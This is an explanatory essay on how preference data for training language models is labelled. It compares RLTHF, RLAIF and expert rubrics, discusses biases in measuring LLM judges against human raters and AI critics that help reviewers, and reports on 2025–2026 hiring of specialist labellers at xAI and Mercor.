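Google's approach can work if the project keeps the notes and collects a separate rating for each quality, as Coyne recommends. Otherwise, a lay rater's score for how well a cardiology answer is organised also counts as a rating of its medical accuracy. Letting raters skip prompts has a weakness too, because they don't always realise that they lack the knowledge a prompt needs.

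Automatic checks can reduce the number of answer pairs that experts need to review. For college-level questions with known answers, Yasunaga and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from one model and compared them with the answer key. They discarded the 20% of questions on which all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong, since these were of no use to the benchmark. For each remaining question, they sent experts one correct and one incorrect answer. The experts still rejected 40% of the samples because an answer with the right conclusion had faulty reasoning, which the comparison with the answer key could not detect.

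### Letting a model label first

A developer can also have a language model label every pair and pay people to correct its likely mistakes. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF* (short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), developed a way to find those mistakes without checking every label. The method works in rounds:

1. An LLM judge, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels all the pairs. A reward model then trains on the labels.
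2. The reward model scores the same pairs. For each one, the developer subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and sorts the pairs by the difference.
3. Pairs with a large positive difference fit the patterns that the reward model has learned, so their labels are probably right. A difference near zero means that the reward model found little to go on. A large negative difference means that the label contradicts the general pattern.
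4. The developer flips the most strongly negative labels automatically. People label the pairs just above them, where mistakes are common but their direction is harder to guess.
5. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times to give it more weight, and on the AI labels that looked most reliable. The process then starts again from step 2.

The researchers ran this on a random quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF, people labelled 6% of the full dataset, and accuracy against human preferences rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, people labelled 7%, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Reward models trained on the full relabelled datasets reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

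The researchers then trained policies with DPO. The table shows how often each policy beat the model it started from, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus the same number of targeted human labels (RLTHF) | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

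Choosing which pairs people labeled mattered more than simply adding human labels. On HH-RLHF, labeling targeted pairs raised the win rate by 8.9 points, while labeling random pairs raised it by 3.3. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy after five rounds was 75.7% without human labels, compared with 87.7% for the full method. Accuracy reached 75.8% when the researchers kept the human labels but neither repeated them nor removed doubtful AI labels.

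Models trained on RLTHF's labels also beat models trained on human labels for every pair. Xu and colleagues attribute this to removing noisy and biased human labels. But the lead is only two or three points, and the judge was a language model, which may score models trained on partly AI-made labels higher. The accuracy figures are also surprisingly high, given that Song and colleagues' models matched only about 69% of HH-RLHF's original test labels, so the RLTHF test probably used cleaner or easier pairs. The corrections seem to have come from labels already in the datasets, so the experiment doesn't show how well newly hired raters would do on the difficult pairs that the method selects.

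Like the programs that search finished datasets for suspect labels, RLTHF looks for labels that don't fit the pattern, so it misses mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently. It might even automatically flip the few correct labels among them. As a check, people label a sample of the most reliable-looking pairs, but this sample is less than 0.1% of the data and could easily contain no drug questions. A developer could guard against this by also having experts audit each important subject.

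The method also suits companies that tune a model on private data that only their own specialists may see, which is the case Xu and colleagues have in mind. At the illustrative price of $10 per pair, expert labels on 6% of 100,000 pairs would cost $60,000, compared with $1 million for labeling them all.

### Whether AI labels can replace lay ones

In 2023, AI labels were already about as good as lay people's on the tasks where lay feedback first succeeded. Google researchers released the first version of a direct comparison, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, that year. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The later version (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2, then Google's main language model. PaLM 2 compared each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and the researchers averaged the results to reduce its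 bias towards one position.

Lee and colleagues compared training a policy on AI labels with training it on human labels. For Reddit summaries, people preferred the AI-label policy to the starting model in 71% of comparisons, and the human-label policy in 73%. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Raters had no clear preference between the two policies. They judged 88% of the AI-label policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label policy. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining AI and human labels did not improve on human labels alone, though they thought other ways of combining them might.

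These tasks needed little specialist knowledge, so the result is stronger evidence about replacing lay raters than about replacing experts. The cost formula also makes AI labels look better than they are, because when one model labels a whole dataset, its biases affect every label, much as a single expert's did in the experiment by Snow and colleagues. So ten thousand labels from one model may contain less independent judgement than the same number from 200 people, even at the same flip rate.

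Gehrmann (2025) claims in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that existing reward models and automatic metrics already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and that only the highest-quality labels can improve them further. This is a position paper that cites other work to support the claim but doesn't test it.

Gehrmann's experiments show that the choice of model matters a great deal. On difficult translation pairs from English to Chinese, a small specialised metric from 2022 picked the version that people had rated higher 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese to English, GPT-4o was well ahead, at 77% to 59%. In another test, models judged whether a news article supported a summary. A model trained on human judgements for that task correlated with people's answers at 0.59, compared with 0.50 for the best general-purpose judge, so human labels were still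 useful for training the specialised judge.

The same test suggests that different LLM judges may make similar mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 89% of summaries, while human raters agreed with one another on 73%. Gehrmann infers that the two models rely on similar features. If so, a majority vote among several LLM judges removes fewer errors than a vote among equally accurate people.

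#### Why judges can look better than people

Developers often justify AI labels by reporting that an AI judge agrees with people more often than people agree with one another. As with the managers who rated business advice, the comparison is biased towards the judge if researchers compare the judge with a pooled label but compare people with one another. Suppose that five raters and a judge are each right on 80% of pairs and make independent errors. Two raters agree on 68% of pairs. The majority of the five is right on 94%, so the judge agrees with the majority on 77%. The judge therefore seems nine points better than people, although it is only as accurate as each rater.

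*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much this affects real evaluations. The researchers used three sets of human ratings from software engineering, covering code summaries, messages describing code changes, and code readability. For a fairer comparison, they held out one rater at a time and measured that person's agreement with the median of the others. They used Krippendorff's alpha for both people and judges.

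On the messages whose explanation of a change divided raters most, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled rating was 0.63, while individual raters' agreement with one another was only 0.40. A held-out rater's agreement with the pooled rating of the others was 0.57, and the difference between that and GPT-4's score was within the margin of error.

Looking only at disputed items also distorts the comparison. Researchers choose those items because the raters disagreed, so agreement among those raters is bound to be low, and a judge who played no part in the selection has an unfair advantage. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed far better than people at judging whether the summary covered the code. But when He and colleagues replaced GPT-4-turbo with a person whose ratings had not been used to select the items, that person's apparent lead was even larger.

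Newer models didn't change the overall result. On the full set of items, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 all fell below the held-out human baseline on nearly every criterion. For example, the models scored between 0.49 and 0.59 when judging how well summaries covered Java code, while people scored 0.84. The main exception was readability, where two systems that combine several AI judges scored 0.52 and 0.46, compared with 0.40 for people. Those differences were not statistically significant.

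These raters could read code, so the study doesn't contradict the claim that models outperform people with no relevant knowledge. But it does mean a developer should compare a model judge with a held-out rater from the pool it would replace. The choice of pool matters too, since the judges Jha tested tended to agree with the crowd over the experts.

### Helping raters check more

AI models can also help people label instead of replacing them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI models to write critiques of code. When the code contained naturally occurring language model errors, people preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. They found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", even though most of those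 tasks did not involve code.

The critics sometimes invented bugs, which could mislead a rater who would otherwise have judged correctly. Teams of contractors and critics caught about as many bugs as the critics alone but reported fewer invented ones, evidently because people dismissed some of the false alarms.

The more often a critic flags sound answers, the less it helps a rater. Suppose a rater choosing between a faulty answer and a sound one is right 70% of the time, and a critic flags 80% of faulty answers. When the critic flags only one of the two, the rater picks the other. Otherwise, the rater chooses unaided. If the critic also flags 20% of sound answers, the rater's accuracy rises to 86%. If it flags half of them, accuracy is 75%, and if it flags more than about 63%, the rater would do better without the critic.

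A lay rater may accept an AI model's critique of an answer without checking it, even though checking a specific objection is usually much easier than finding it. A programmer can run the input that supposedly causes a crash, and a lay rater can look up a named drug interaction. With a critic's help, a lay rater might therefore approach an expert's accuracy on claims that can be checked against a reliable reference. The risk is greatest when the critic makes the same mistake as the answer it is reviewing, because it then raises no objection and the false claim looks verified.

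#### Criteria that experts write once

An expert can also write a rubric listing what a good answer must contain. For the painkiller question, a pharmacist might require a warning that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect. A lay rater or an LLM judge can then check for the warning without knowing any pharmacology. A rubric for one prompt can be used on every answer the policy gives to that prompt during training. If it takes three hours to write at $250 an hour and raters apply it to an illustrative 1,000 answers, the expert's work costs $0.75 per answer.

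A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes how this work is organised at Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. On one project, several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. According to the article, a program can test whether code runs, but no objective test shows whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so developers pay professionals to create one.

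Rubrics are only as good as their definitions, and Gehrmann points out that even a common term such as "hallucination rate" has widely varying definitions. A rubric also covers only the faults its author foresaw. An answer could satisfy it by including the warning about lisinopril and still recommend a dangerous dose of paracetamol. If experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words, as Lin and colleagues suggest, the rubric will leave some of it out.

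### The shift towards hiring experts

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began replacing generalist labellers with specialists. That September it laid off at least 500 of the "AI tutors" who labelled data for its Grok chatbot, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), which cites Business Insider. The Decoder's *xAI cuts 500 jobs* puts the loss at a third of the team and adds that staff had to take skills tests shortly before the cuts. In a post quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025), xAI said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields including science, finance and medicine.

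The following March, xAI was still advertising for bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). By June it had paused hiring specialists, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). That report notes that rivals rely more on contractors from outside companies, so the pause doesn't necessarily mean that demand for experts had fallen elsewhere.

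Those outside companies spent heavily in 2026. A New York Times feature, reprinted as The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), reports that Mercor paid 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each a day. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys in October.

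Such headline rates are a poor guide to what expertise generally costs. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a tracker run by the job board AITraining.jobs, compared advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents in early December 2026. The median was $300 an hour on the highest-paying platform and $24 on the lowest-paying. The roles probably differ in difficulty and required experience, but a developer would reach a very different conclusion by using $300 rather than $24 in the cost formula.

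Many of the new expert jobs involve writing prompts, model answers and rubrics. This work produces a different kind of data from a choice between two answers, so the hiring figures also don't show that experts are replacing lay raters at the same task. Some generalist work continues. After Mercor's client cancelled the rubric project, one of its writers, a former journalist, took another Mercor job rating conversations between a chatbot and people who seemed to be practising their English. She judged whether the chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone.
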